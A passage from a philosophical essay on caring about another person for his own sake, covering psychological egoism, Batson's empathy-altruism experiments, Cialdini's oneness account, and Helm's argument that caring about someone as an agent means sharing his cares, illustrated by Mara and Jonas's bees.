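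Löschke's objection succeeds against this proposal, because a value that counts equally for everyone can't by itself favour Becca's mother. But consequentialists have other options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Railton thinks that we do more good in the long run if we are disposed to act directly for our friends than if we follow consequentialist principles each time. On that view, Becca's special concern for her mother has an impersonal justification, but the concern itself isn't impersonal, because she is thinking about her mother when she runs towards her.

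### Compassion for strangers

We might also call compassion or moral concern "impersonal" in a different sense, because it doesn't depend on who the other person is to us. Such concern can still be for his own sake, and "non-intimate" is a clearer name for it.

Suppose a cyclist falls off outside the office and Mara runs out to help, as she would for anyone. Once she is kneeling beside him, she would not be comforted to hear that another cyclist across town had just escaped injury. Although anyone in his position could have aroused her concern, it will now be satisfied only if he is all right. Helm allows for this kind of concern. In the entry on friendship, he describes friendships as deeper and more intimate than other relationships that involve mutual caring, such as those between colleagues. So Mara and Jonas need not be close for her to care about him for his sake.

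A harder case is Jennifer Whiting's "impersonal" friendship, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Whiting argues that we should care about a friend for the same reason we should care about ourselves, because an excellent character is valuable whoever has it. She holds that many people have such characters and are equally worthy of our concern, and that we become attached to only a few of them largely by accident. David Brink objects that this account leaves out friends' shared history, which we need to justify concern for a friend as a friend.

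Brink may be right about friendship, but people can care about someone for his sake with very little shared history, as Mara does with the cyclist. It matters more whether the concern would transfer to anyone with an equally good character. Helm defends Whiting on this point, because on Whiting's account a person is also committed to reminding her friend of what is valuable and keeping him from going astray. If Mara has this commitment to Jonas, she can't fulfill it by finding someone better.

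### Mixed motives and how they change

Most people have more than one kind of concern for the people around them. Kapur (1991), in *Consequentialism and Friendship*, allows for this by defining an "end friendship" as one in which a person does not love her friend solely, or even primarily, as a means to something else, such as amusement or a better career. She can still value the friend partly for lifts to work. A single feature can also matter in two ways. Tenen imagines a cyclist who values a bike because it wins races and also appreciates the sleek design that makes it so fast. Mara may similarly value Jonas's reliability both because it gets her to the office on time and because she admires it.

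When motives are mixed, a change in circumstances may remove only some of the concern. Once the neighbour takes over the driving, Mara might stop asking about Jonas's colds but still lie awake the night before his surgery.

Motives also change over time. Aristotle noticed that lovers often part when their looks fade, but that many stay together "if familiarity has led them to love each other's characters". Hildebrand describes people who look for friends because they are lonely and later keep up the friendships out of concern for their friends. Needing someone can also help us to see his value. When we think about how much our parents have done for us, we may realise how much they mean to us and want to look after them, whatever it takes. Hildebrand doubts that need and concern are ever completely separate in ordinary friendships, but accepts that a relationship based on need alone would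 hardly be a friendship.

If Jonas lost his licence, Mara might go back to taking the bus and find that she still wanted to know how he was. Her concern would have begun as instrumental and become non-instrumental. That alone would not show that she cared about him for his sake, because people who come to want money for its own sake go through the same change. We would have to see how she responded to parts of his life that had never been any use to her. If his brother stopped writing to him, she might be annoyed that he was poor company again, or she might be sad for him.

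## Whether people ever care about others non-instrumentally

If Mara is sad for Jonas when his brother stops writing, a psychological egoist would say that she is still looking after herself. Egoists can admit that her sadness is sincere and that people often help each other, but they think both come from self-interest. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) quotes La Rochefoucauld, the seventeenth-century maxim writer, who thought that even the most disinterested love was "but a kind of bargain" that people make out of self-love, hoping to profit.

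The strong form of psychological egoism holds that nobody ever cares about others non-instrumentally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes two weaker forms. One holds that a desire for our own good is always among our motives, and the other that we never knowingly make ourselves worse off for someone else. Mara could care about Jonas for his sake even if both weaker forms were true, so only the strong form matters here.

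Some egoists reach the strong doctrine by watching how people behave. But others can always reply that they have known kinder people. So egoists often argue instead that no action could be altruistic, whoever performs it.

### Wanting to help and enjoying it

Suppose Mara drives for an hour to collect a queen bee for Jonas. Nobody forced her, so she must have wanted to go. The egoist infers that she was pleasing herself.

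This confuses whose desire it is with what the desire is for. Mara's beliefs are all hers, but they aren't all about her, and the same is true of her desires. A desire is self-interested if it is for some good to the person who has it, and this one seems to be for Jonas to have his queen. An egoist could call every desire self-interested simply because somebody has it. But then a woman who gave a kidney to a stranger would be as self-interested as a man who robbed a stranger, and the egoist would no longer be denying anything that other people believe.

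A better argument appeals to satisfaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version that draws on Plato's dialogues. A hungry man wants food only because he expects a feeling of satisfaction from eating it. If all desires are like hunger, and a desire motivates every action, then Mara wants Jonas to have his queen only for the warm feeling she will get when he opens the box.

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, gave the classic reply in *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He argued that we take pleasure in getting something only because we already desire the thing itself, rather than the pleasure. A neighbour who didn't care what happened to Jonas's bees would get no warm feeling from seeing the queen arrive. If Mara does get a warm feeling, she must already have wanted something other than that feeling.

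Some desires also don't fit the model of hunger. In the encyclopedia's example, a parent tries to help his young children prosper long after his death. He won't be there to enjoy it, and since he can only hope that his plans will work, he gets little satisfaction from them now. An egoist might say that he does it for whatever peace of mind it gives him. But if peace of mind were all he wanted, a hypnotist who convinced him that the children would be rich would serve him as well as a savings account.

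Butler's reply does not rule out egoism. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson point out in *Unto Others* (1998) that a desire can come before a pleasure without being ultimate. Mara may have decided to take an interest in Jonas because she noticed that people with friends to fuss over seem happier. His good news would then please her because she wanted him to be well, but she would want him to be well for the sake of such pleasures.

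Butler also did not show that any of our desires aim at another person's well-being. His point about pleasure applies equally to revenge, since a man who enjoys his enemy's ruin must already have wanted it. It also applies to Darwall's man with the ironed shirts, who wants something for its own sake but not for the sake of any person.

The biggest gap in Butler's reply concerns unpleasant feelings, because these don't always presuppose concern for another person. A crying baby on a train can distress passengers who have no particular wish about the baby, and they may help the mother find its dummy just to get some quiet. Perhaps people only ever help others in trouble to relieve their own distress. But someone who only wants relief could move to another carriage instead of helping, and psychologists can test whether people take that kind of option.

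### Elaine and the electric shocks

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent much of his career on such tests. He studied what he called empathic concern, a feeling for someone in need that includes sympathy, compassion and tenderness. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that this feeling produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit the person in need (Batson and Shaw, 1991, *Evidence for Altruism*).

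Batson, Duncan and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 1981, in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* They asked 44 women students, one at a time, to watch another student, Elaine, over what seemed to be closed-circuit television. Elaine was actually an actress on videotape. She appeared to be receiving electric shocks while trying to remember numbers, and to be finding the shocks hard to bear. After two rounds she explained that as a child she had fallen from a horse onto an electric fence. The research assistant then suggested that the student who was watching might take Elaine's place.

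The researchers varied two things. They told half of the students that they had to watch only the first two rounds, so a student who said no could leave at once. They told the others that they would have to watch as many as ten. The researchers also gave each student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with answers either very similar to the student's own or very different. They expected students to feel more empathy for Elaine if she seemed similar to them.

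If the students helped only to end their own distress, they would have helped less when leaving was easy, whatever they felt about Elaine. If empathy made them want Elaine to be spared, leaving would not give them what they wanted, so those with high empathy would have helped even when leaving was easy. The table gives the share of students who offered to take the shocks.

| | Could leave at once | Had to keep watching |
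|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the student (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

When Elaine was unlike them, most students helped only if they would otherwise have had to watch her, as people do when they want to end their own distress. But when she was like them, nearly all helped even though they were free to leave.

With eleven students in each group, 18% is two people. But a second experiment with 48 students gave similar results by another method. The researchers gave each student a harmless pill and described a side effect. Some students expected the pill to make them uneasy, so they could blame it for their discomfort and interpret their remaining feelings as concern for Elaine. Others expected it to make them feel warm and sensitive, so they were more likely to interpret their reaction to Elaine as discomfort. When they could leave at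 once, 83% of the students who thought they felt concern offered to help, against 33% of those who thought they felt discomfort. When they had to keep watching, the figures were 58% and 75% respectively.

However, a student who felt strongly for Elaine might have taken the shocks to avoid lying awake thinking about her after leaving the room. Stocks, Lishner and Decker tested this possibility in *Altruism or Psychological Escape?* (2009) by leading some participants to believe that a training technique would soon erase their memory of a person in need. Participants with high empathy still helped at a high rate, even when they expected to forget the person.

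Batson and his collaborators also tested whether people who feel empathy help in order to avoid disapproval, guilt, shame or sadness, and reported in each case that the motive did not explain the helping. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) is the most relevant to the argument from satisfaction, because its three experiments tested whether people help in order to share the other person's joy when things improve. In one experiment, some participants expected to hear how a young woman was getting on if they helped her, and others knew that they would never hear. If participants with high empathy were after shared joy, they should have been less willing to help when they would not hear the result, but they were not. In the other two, participants learned how likely it was that news of someone in need would be good, and then chose whether to receive it. Participants seeking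 shared joy should have asked for news more often when it was likely to be good, but those with high empathy did not.

### Cialdini's explanation

Robert Cialdini, a psychologist who had defended egoistic explanations of helping for years, acknowledged that these were careful experiments. But in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) argued that the series had a weakness that no single experiment had, because each experiment ruled out one selfish motive in one situation. People might act from fear of disapproval in one situation and to relieve sadness in another, so ruling out a different selfish motive in each experiment would not show that people helped unselfishly in any of them.

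They also proposed a new explanation for why people help, a feeling they called "oneness". When we take someone's point of view, or are close to her, we may come to see part of ourselves in her. If I help you because I see myself in you, my help may not be selfless.

In their first study, 90 students at Arizona State University each described a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, preferably a brother or sister, depending on their group. The students then imagined that this person had just been evicted and chose how much they would help. The seven options ranged from no help, to an apartment guide or a few hours of driving around, to increasingly long stays in the student's home. The students also rated their sadness, distress, empathic concern and oneness. In this study and two others, empathic concern no longer predicted willingness to help once the researchers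 took oneness into account. Cialdini and colleagues concluded that empathic concern may be mainly an emotional signal of oneness.

This result is less direct than Batson's. The students only said what they would do, hypothetically, for someone who had lost a home. The researchers varied how close that person was to the student, but closeness increases both concern and oneness, so varying it can't show which of the two leads people to help. A student might also feel at one with her sister partly because she cares about her.

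Batson agreed that his hypothesis requires people to distinguish themselves from others, since otherwise there would be no difference between helping oneself and helping someone else. But he doubted that the distinction ever breaks down, "except perhaps in some mystical states", and thought that attachment might sharpen it. In an experimental reply in the same issue of the journal, Batson, Sager and colleagues reported that empathy increased offers of help in a way that their measures of self-other merging could not explain.

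Cialdini and colleagues grant that only people's ideas of who they are can merge, and that nobody confuses her own body or situation with another person's. This weakens their conclusion. A student who offers her sister the spare room knows that her sister is the one with nowhere to sleep, and she wants her sister to have a bed. If wanting that counts as self-interest because she sees herself in her sister, then self-interest includes much of what we ordinarily call altruism. Oneness might explain why we care about certain people without showing that we care only about ourselves.

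But if the student would stop caring about her sister once she no longer saw herself in her, her concern would be incidental, like Mara's pleasure in the career of anyone from her village. Some philosophers who define love as a union between two people face a similar worry.

Cialdini and colleagues also appeal to evolution. Helping people who share our genes helps copies of those genes survive, and we recognise such people by kinship, similarity and familiarity. But this would explain how a tendency to care about some people more than others evolved. It wouldn't show what goal a person with that tendency has. For example, sexual desire evolved because it leads to children, but plenty of people who feel it use contraception.

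### Larger studies

Many of the early experiments were small. Psychologists have since repeated some of them with more people and have preregistered their studies, which means fixing the predictions and analyses before collecting the data. *Digital Altruists* (2018), one such study that McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues ran online, tested a method Batson and others had often used to produce empathy, telling some participants to imagine how a person in need feels and others to stay objective. Compared with giving no instructions, telling people to imagine the person's feelings did not clearly increase their concern, but telling them to stay objective reduced it. People seemed to feel concern without prompting. Those who felt more concern wrote the person more supportive messages, and self-other overlap did not explain this.

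Other results have been less encouraging. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* (Lönnqvist and Walkowitz, 2019) did not find that inducing empathy made people more generous when they divided real money.

McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, repeated a 1986 experiment with 280 undergraduates. The students learned about a lonely stranger whom they could help. The researchers told some students to take her perspective, and promised some that their decision would remain anonymous. The instructions mostly changed what the students felt and believed in the expected ways, but neither the instructions nor the promise of anonymity significantly changed how much they helped. Students who felt more empathy did help more. McCauley and colleagues call the replication "partially successful".

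These results weaken the claim that empathy causes helping. Warm-hearted people may feel more empathy and also help more, without the empathy causing the help. But the results do not favour egoism either. If the students had helped mainly to avoid looking selfish, they should have helped more when other people would find out, but there was no significant sign of that. In the same study, students who endorsed a general principle of caring for people in need seemed to help out of real concern, while those who liked to display their moral character seemed to help to avoid disapproval.

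An egoist can always propose another hidden benefit, but it has to be something that people want and expect to get by helping, and that they can't get more easily by leaving, forgetting or not hearing the outcome. No benefit yet proposed fits all of these results, so it is more reasonable to believe that some people sometimes want a stranger to be better off, and not as a means to anything else. The experiments can't establish much about caring, because caring lasts and a student who takes Elaine's shocks may not think of her again. Still, if people can want this for a stranger they have watched for a few minutes, it would be odd if Mara could not want it for Jonas after several years.

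### Whose desire moves the helper?

Mara's drive to collect the queen may come from a desire of her own, even if that desire isn't selfish. The philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid asks whether it must in *Lending a Hand* (2009). He begins with two claims that seem plausible. The first is that people perform an action only if something they themselves want makes sense of it. The second is that true altruists do things because of what someone else wants, not because of what they want themselves. Together, these imply that an altruist's behaviour is never her own action.

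Most philosophers who discuss the conflict give up the claim about altruists. Sober and Wilson argue that people's own desires can aim at something other than their own well-being, and Philip Kitcher thinks the puzzle is a confusion. In Schmid's summary of this standard view, "altruists are normal agents, just that they have nicer desires". On this view, Mara knows that Jonas wants a queen, and she has her own desire that he get what he wants. Without that desire, his wanting a queen would be just another fact about him.

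Schmid accepts this explanation when people have thought about what they are doing, but doubts that it fits small, quick favours between strangers. He retells a story from the economist Herbert Gintis, who once couldn't open the door of a conference building. A woman passing by pressed the button for him and walked on without waiting for thanks. The natural explanation is that she pressed it because he wanted to get in. Schmid argues that this may be the whole explanation, and that his desire moved her to act without her first forming a desire that he be satisfied. Schmid thus agrees with Amartya Sen, who thought that economists would need more than kinder preferences to explain how people behave.

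Schmid can accept the obvious objection that the woman must have wanted to press the button, since she pressed it on purpose. He distinguishes two roles that desires play. Anyone who intends to go to the dentist wants to go, in the thin sense that wanting is part of intending, but a different desire, to avoid toothache, explains the intention. The woman wanted to press the button in the same thin sense, but Gintis's desire to get inside may explain her intention. Schmid keeps the principle that what each person does is her own action, but rejects the principle that every explanation of it must end with something she wants. When the woman helps Gintis, the action is still hers, and she is responsible for it.

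But she would not have pressed the button for a man with a crowbar, and other people may have walked past Gintis without helping. Something about her must explain why his desire moved her. This is a good objection, but it may show only that she was disposed to respond to people's desires, not that she had a further desire of her own. Similarly, a man who sees wet streets and concludes that it has rained must be disposed to draw such conclusions, but his disposition is not an extra belief from which he reasons. Thomas Nagel made a related point about desire in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). If another person's need moves me to act, we can say that I wanted to help, but we may mean only that the need moved me.

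Part of the disagreement is about the word "desire". Philosophers in this debate often use it to cover wishes, commitments and inclinations of every kind, and in that sense the woman's readiness to help might itself be a desire. The rest of the disagreement is about her reasons for helping. On the standard view, her own wish that Gintis be satisfied is a basic part of why she helped. Schmid's description seems truer to such cases, since she may have noticed only a man who couldn't open a door.

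Neither explanation supports egoism, because a desire for someone else to get what he wants is not a desire for one's own good. But Schmid's example shows that one person can act on another's desire without caring about him. The woman may have forgotten Gintis soon afterwards, whereas Mara's care for Jonas involves lasting attitudes of her own.

### Helping a partner in a shared task

People often help each other because they are doing something together. Salice and Satne (2020), in *Helping Others in Interaction*, imagine two philosophers, Alba and Simon, who decide to write a paper. Each intends that they write it together, and each may drop the plan if the other does. When Simon gets stuck on his half, Alba works out the problem for him because otherwise her own intention to write the paper with him will fail.

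Alba knows that she is helping Simon, so her help is no accident, but she need not have intended to help him. Salice and Satne compare her to a cook who knows that making mayonnaise will leave the kitchen in a mess. He makes the mess intentionally in a sense, but he isn't trying to make it. They call Alba's help indirect. It would be direct if she also intended to contribute to Simon's goal, and for that she would need a further motive, such as feeling for him or wanting the department to think well of her.

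In a second story, Alba and Simon live in a small mountain community that decides to build a bridge. Alba misses the meeting and doesn't much mind whether there is a bridge, but she accepts the decision. She has to list the materials and Simon has to find suppliers. If Simon can't find any, the whole community has a problem. Salice and Satne argue that in trying to solve the community's problem, Alba is also trying to solve Simon's, because his task is part of theirs. Her help is therefore direct even though she has no motive beyond the shared intention. Unlike with the paper, she can't drop her part simply because Simon has dropped his, since the community still intends to build the bridge.

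Wanting to solve the community's problem may not mean wanting to solve Simon's. Alba could get the bridge built by giving Simon's job of finding suppliers to somebody more competent, but Simon, who wanted to do his part, might not feel that she had helped him at all. Whether she is helping him depends on whether she wants him to succeed in his part or only wants it done.

Even if the argument works, direct help need not be for Simon's sake. Salice and Satne say that whether help is direct or indirect is independent of whether it is altruistic or selfish. Alba might help Simon directly for the sake of her reputation, or care a great deal about him but help him only indirectly. In the bridge story, she helps him as a member of the community, and would do the same for any other member. If that is her only reason, any concern she has for him is incidental.

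The distinction also affects how we should interpret small children's behaviour. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children as young as about 14 months will help an adult complete a task he is failing at. Tomasello attributes this to an inborn altruistic tendency. Salice and Satne suggest that the child may instead see the task as something "we" are doing. They point to evidence that children of this age cooperate more readily with adults from their own cultural group, but they present the idea as a suggestion for further research. A toddler who picks up a dropped clothes peg is unlikely to be thinking of her reputation, but she may care more about getting the washing hung than about the man hanging it. Her response to his being hurt would be better evidence of whether she cares about him.

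## Why caring about an agent involves sharing her cares

Helm argues from three premises that if Mara cares about Jonas as an agent, she has to take some interest in his bees. This doesn't follow just from the claim that people sometimes care about one another for their own sakes.

1. To care about something is to respond to its well-being, and what counts as its well-being depends on what kind of thing one takes it to be.
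2. To care about an agent as an agent is to care about her as a being to whom things matter.
3. The well-being of such a being depends partly on how the things she cares about fare.
4. So caring about an agent as an agent commits one to attend, feel and act with regard to what she cares about, for her sake.

Helm does not number the steps, and some are closer to his own words than others. The water pitcher example makes the point in premise 1. Premise 2 substitutes Helm's definition of an agent into the phrase "as an agent". The conclusion is close to what Helm wrote in 2002. Premise 3 is a reconstruction, and it needs more support than the others.

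### From the pitcher to Jonas

The passage in Helm's own text closest to premise 3 is about persons, who can care about what kind of life they lead as well as about things in the world. According to Helm, a person's well-being is more than her physical and psychological health. It also depends on whether she upholds the values that make her the person she is, and therefore on whether she lives the kind of life worth living for her. Athanassoulis's review of *Love, Friendship & the Self* reports a broader version of this claim, that any agent's well-being depends on the exercise of his capacities as an agent.

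Neither version quite amounts to premise 3. Suppose Jonas does everything a good beekeeper should and still loses all his colonies in a wet winter. He has upheld his values and exercised his capacities, so it is not obvious that he is any worse off. But Jonas cares about the bees as well as about being a good beekeeper, and he feeds them and treats them for mites so that they will live. If they die, he has failed at what he was doing, even though he has nothing to be ashamed of. So premise 3 also requires that an agent does well partly by succeeding in what he cares about, not just by trying. This is plausible, though some theories of well-being deny it, and it is also open to question whether concern should follow a person's ends instead of his well-being.

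If premise 3 is true, it is difficult for Mara to respond to Jonas's well-being as a whole and leave the bees out of it. The pitcher's owner can't care whether it pours well and be indifferent to the spout, because pouring well depends on the spout. Similarly, Mara can't tell how Jonas is doing without knowing, among other things, how the bees are. His face shows her how he feels, but he may feel fine because he hasn't opened the hives since October.

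Mara's concern for Jonas therefore commits her to responding to the bees, though she may not always respond, since people often fail to do what consistency requires. She can forget the bees for a month and still care about Jonas. But because caring is a pattern of responses, she would not care about him as an agent if nothing he cared about ever moved her.

She also can't respond to cares she doesn't know about. When they first shared an office, Mara may already have cared a little about Jonas, though she hadn't yet heard of the bees. Her concern then called for curiosity. Someone who cares about a new colleague has to find out what matters to him, just as someone who inherits an odd-looking tool and wants to look after it has to find out what it is for. Mara could do this by asking Jonas about his weekend and listening to the answer.

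### Focus and subfocus

When Mara shares Jonas's care for the bees, Jonas is the focus of her emotions and the bees are their subfocus. To introduce the idea of a subfocus, Helm imagines reading a star quarterback's paper and finding more and more evidence of plagiarism. He knows what he should do but fears reprisals from supporters of the athletics department. He ought to be ashamed if he gives in, and he may be proud if he stands firm under heavy pressure. These feelings all concern his being a good professor, which is their subfocus. Their focus is Helm himself, because what is at stake is whether he lives as he thinks he should.

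Helm uses another example to show that the feelings are not focused on teaching. His daughter breaks her leg just as his class is about to begin, and he takes her to hospital. If these feelings depended only on being a good professor, he would have reason to be ashamed of missing the class. He has no such reason, because in his life as a whole his daughter comes first on such a day. What he has reason to feel therefore depends on the place each thing he values has among the others.

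Mara's feelings about the bees have to reflect their place in Jonas's life. Suppose his brother falls ill in May, when colonies tend to swarm. Jonas goes to see him, misses an inspection, and loses half the bees from his best hive. Mara is sorry about the bees, but she doesn't think he should have stayed home to look after them. Someone who cared only about the bees might well think so.

Mara and Jonas can therefore both fear the frost, but their fears can differ in focus. Stonestreet's review of *Love, Friendship & the Self* explains that, for Helm, when someone merely cares about a thing, that thing is the focus of his emotions. When he values it as part of who he is, he himself is the focus and the thing may be a subfocus. If Jonas merely cares about the bees, his fear is focused on them. Mara cares about the bees because she cares about Jonas, so her fear is focused on him.

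The focus can also be Mara herself. Helm can be proud of the US soccer team for a good showing at the World Cup, and this pride is about himself, because the players represent a country he values belonging to. He can also be proud of a colleague who wins a prestigious fellowship, without thinking any better of himself. If Jonas wins a prize at the county honey show, Mara may be proud of him for his sake, or she may be proud only because she likes working in the same office as a prizewinner.

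### Worrying before Jonas does

Mara is responding to what happens to the bees, so, as with the farmer's spraying, her worry doesn't depend on Jonas being worried too. If she spots mites in a photograph he sent her, she can worry for his sake while he is still cheerful.

SciPod's *Being on Someone's Side*, a popular summary of work by the philosopher Neil Roughley, gives the similar case of a parent who is indignant on behalf of a child who does not yet understand what has happened. A lawyer can also argue forcefully for a frightened client without being afraid herself. On Roughley's account, someone acts or feels on another person's behalf when she takes on one of his goals because it is his. Facts that had nothing to do with her then become reasons for her. If I take on your goal of getting medicine, I have a reason to hurry when the chemist's is about to close. A forecast of frost gives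 Mara a reason to ring Jonas that she would not have if he collected stamps.

A person can act on someone's behalf without sharing his care. A lawyer, for example, may take on her client's goal for a fee and forget it after the verdict. Roughley also starts from a person's goals rather than from what would be good for him, whereas Helm starts from Jonas's well-being to argue that someone who cares about Jonas will also care about the bees.

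### Empathy and sympathy

Darwall distinguishes empathy from sympathy. When we empathise with someone, we imagine her point of view and feel things as we suppose she feels them. When we sympathise, we feel as someone who cares about her would. In Darwall's example of a deeply depressed person, empathising means imagining how worthless she feels, while if we sympathise, she and her well-being seem important to us, even if they don't seem important to her.

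Suppose Jonas becomes depressed one winter. He stays in bed, although he knows an evening with friends would do him more good. Like the depressed man Darwall imagines, he can't see why his own good should matter. By empathising with him, Mara can get some idea of how pointless looking after himself seems to him. But if that were all she felt, she would have no more reason than he has to get him out of bed. Sharing his cares is closer to sympathy, because it begins with her caring about him. In February she puts sugar in his hives so that the colonies will still be alive when he is better.

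Darwall notes that depressed people don't entirely lose their values. Jonas may still care about the bees when he cares very little about himself. He might then be glad for the bees' sake that Mara fed them, and puzzled that she did it for his sake.

But sympathy alone would not have led Mara to the hives. She might have brought Jonas soup all winter and let the bees starve. To share his cares, she has to know how things look to him when he is well, and empathy is a good way to find out. Darwall thinks that, from the point of view of someone who cares about a person, that person's values count only to the extent that his well-being reflects them. So he would have to accept something like premise 3 to agree that Mara must share Jonas's care for the bees.

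### Four versions of Mara

Mara could have any of several reasons for lifting boxes and asking after the bees, so we compare four versions of her. The sharer cares about the bees for Jonas's sake, while the bee-lover cares about them for their own sake. The honey-seller is there for a cut of the profits, and the pleaser wants only for Jonas to feel pleased. The table shows how each would probably respond to four events.

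| | The sharer | The bee-lover | The honey-seller | The pleaser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas wins a prize for his honey | Glad for him, and glad that his colonies did so well | Glad if it means that the bees are healthy | Glad, and puts up the price | Glad because he is beaming |
| Mites infest a hive and Jonas hasn't noticed | Worries for his sake and tells him | Worries about the bees and wants someone to treat them | Worries about the harvest | Doesn't worry, unless she expects him to find out |
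| Jonas happily gives up beekeeping | Glad for him, and loses her reason to worry about the bees | Worries about who will look after them | Tries to change his mind or finds another supplier | Glad because he is happy |
| A neighbour deceives Jonas into thinking that the hives are thriving | Sorry about the bees for his sake, and sorry that he doesn't know | Sorry about the bees, and minds the lie only if it delays treatment | Sorry about the honey, and minds the lie only if it costs her more | Content, and hopes he never finds out |

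The prize doesn't help much to tell the four apart, since all of them could be glad about it. Worry about the mites narrows things down more, but a worried Mara could still be the bee-lover or the honey-seller. Those two would still care what happened to the hives after Jonas had happily given them up, whereas the sharer would no longer have her reason to. These motives are harder to separate in real people, because anyone who spends enough time with bees may grow fond of them.

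The pleaser can closely resemble the sharer. She may worry about the mites because Jonas will be miserable when he discovers them, and she too would stop worrying if he gave up the bees. The two women differ when the bees do badly and Jonas never finds out. Suppose he breaks his leg and a neighbour looks after the hives. The neighbour lets the bees die, tells Jonas that they are thriving, and secretly buys new colonies before he can walk. The pleaser has nothing to regret, but the sharer regrets that Jonas's bees have died. She might decide not to tell him if he were very ill, but she wouldn't think that all was well. She would be sorry about the bees even if the neighbour had made an honest mistake, so her regret isn't just disapproval of lying.

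People can reasonably disagree about whether the deceived Jonas gets anything out of his belief. Darwall imagines a man who happily believes that his novel has sold 10,000 copies, when it has sold 12. Darwall thinks two people could agree on every other fact about this man and still disagree about whether the belief does him any good. They would be disagreeing about whether someone who cared about him should want him to have it. Darwall wants his own children's lives to seem valuable to them and to be valuable. He thinks that either might do them some good without the other, but that the two together would do far more. Similarly, the sharer can allow that Jonas's pleasant but false belief is worth something, though far less than having the bees as well.

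*Radical empathy*, a series of essays on the forum LessWrong, criticises hedonism and most theories based on desires or preferences on similar grounds. It recommends concern for what people care about rather than for the caring itself, which includes pleasure and satisfaction. Jonas cares about the bees. His pleasure is a response to their doing well, and the pleaser is concerned only with that response.

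### Does "as an agent" assume the conclusion?

A critic may suspect that the words "as an agent" make the thesis true by definition after all. If so, anyone who cares about Jonas in some other way can ignore the argument.

The suspicion is mistaken about what the words imply, because one can accept premises 1 and 2 and still reject the conclusion. Consider a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly. She can agree that Jonas is a being to whom things matter, and she can want him to do well as such a being. But she thinks that doing well, for him, consists in feeling good, so she will be interested in the bees only because they affect his mood. She is like the pleaser, except that she has a theory of well-being to support her approach. If she is wrong, her mistake is about well-being rather than the definition of "agent", so answering her requires a defense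 of premise 3.

The critic is right that the argument doesn't cover other kinds of concern. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, I can care about a person for her own sake just as I care about my dog, though that isn't personal enough to be love. Dogs are also agents on Helm's definition, so even a dog's owner may have to take some interest in what the dog cares about, such as its ball. But plenty of owners want only that the dog be warm, fed and free of fleas. If Mara wanted only the equivalent for Jonas, the argument would not show that she was insincere or selfish.

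Mara might ask why she should think of Jonas as an agent. The owner of the pitcher can care about it as a tool or as a work of art, and neither choice is a mistake. But nothing matters to the pitcher, so the owner's point of view is the only one involved. Jonas has his own point of view, and things can go well or badly for him however Mara prefers to think of him. If she really cares about him for his sake, her concern should respond to that. This reply goes beyond the pitcher example, and it needs a qualification, since people often have good reason to attend to only part of someone's well-being. An intensive-care nurse watches Jonas's breathing and blood pressure and leaves the bees to others. Still, if he woke up and asked who was feeding them, and she couldn't see why he wanted to know, she would be missing something.

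### Parts of a life and means to it

Another objection is that Mara still treats the bees as a means. Helm says that his wife's piping is valuable to him "only as contributing to her well-being", which can sound as though the piping were a device for producing well-being. Mara would then value the bees as a means to Jonas's well-being, just as the honey-seller values them as a means to money.

A thing can contribute to something by being part of it, as juice contributes to breakfast, or by being a means to it, as a spoon does. A means brings about something distinct from itself, so anything else that brought about the same result would do as well. If a damp cloth calmed Jonas's bees as well as his smoker does, he would lose nothing by using the cloth. But when a part is lost, some of the whole is lost with it. Helm regards a person's values as parts of her identity, which consists of the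 things she values and how she ranks them. She doesn't have an identity first and then take up projects to promote it. So when Helm cares how his wife's piping goes, he is already caring about how part of her life goes.

One might reply that piping is something Helm's wife does, whereas the bees are no part of Jonas. Darwall draws a distinction that seems to support this reply. The beauty of Samuel Barber's "Knoxville: Summer of 1915" is in the music, but the benefit to an attentive listener lies in appreciating it. On this view, the benefit to Jonas lies in looking after the bees and seeing their worth. Their survival seems to be something he needs for that activity, much as a listener needs a decent orchestra.

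However, success in an activity includes its result. Keeping the ball out of the net is part of making a save, not a means to it. In the same way, the bees' survival is part of Jonas's bringing them through the winter. If they die in January, he has not brought them through, however much he enjoyed wrapping the hives. This answer works only for things a person helps bring about. Jonas may also care about a rare bumblebee species on an island he will never visit. If it dies out, none of his activities has failed, and whether his life has gone any worse is part of the dispute over premise 3.

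Mara would lose her reason for being interested in the bees if Jonas stopped caring about them, but this does not make her interest instrumental. Candace valued her ring only for her partner's sake, yet no other ring would have done. If the colonies died and Jonas later got as much pleasure from a choir, Mara would be glad about the choir but could still be sorry that the bees he cared about had died. By contrast, if he lost his bee smoker and found another just as good, she would have nothing to be sorry about.

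### The cares Mara doesn't share

Besides the bees, Jonas cares about his brother and sister, a local footpath, the correct use of the semicolon, and a cricket team. Mara has a life of her own, and she can care about Jonas without sharing all of these cares. If caring about him required sharing every one, nobody would ever have cared about him, and probably nobody would ever have cared about anyone.

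Lopez-Cantero presses this point with the example of a couple, Angela and Silvio. Manchester United is part of what makes Angela's life worth living, and Silvio doesn't care about the club at all. But he thinks highly of her passion for it, and when she is happy about a victory, he is happy too. Lopez-Cantero describes him as happy about Angela, not about Manchester United. She concludes that the club need not be a subfocus of his emotions, and that he plausibly loves Angela anyway.

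Silvio may share more of this care than the description suggests. Lopez-Cantero adds that he will make sure not to arrange a family dinner for the night of the Champions League final, because he notices that the day is important to Angela. So he pays some attention to the club and acts on it for her sake. To tell whether he also has feelings about the club, we need to know what prompts them. Suppose the club wins the final while Angela is on a long flight and can't hear the result. If Silvio is pleased for her as soon as he sees the score, then the club's success matters to him because it matters to her, and he shares her care. If he feels nothing until she lands and starts smiling, he is responding only to her mood, and is like the pleaser where football is concerned.

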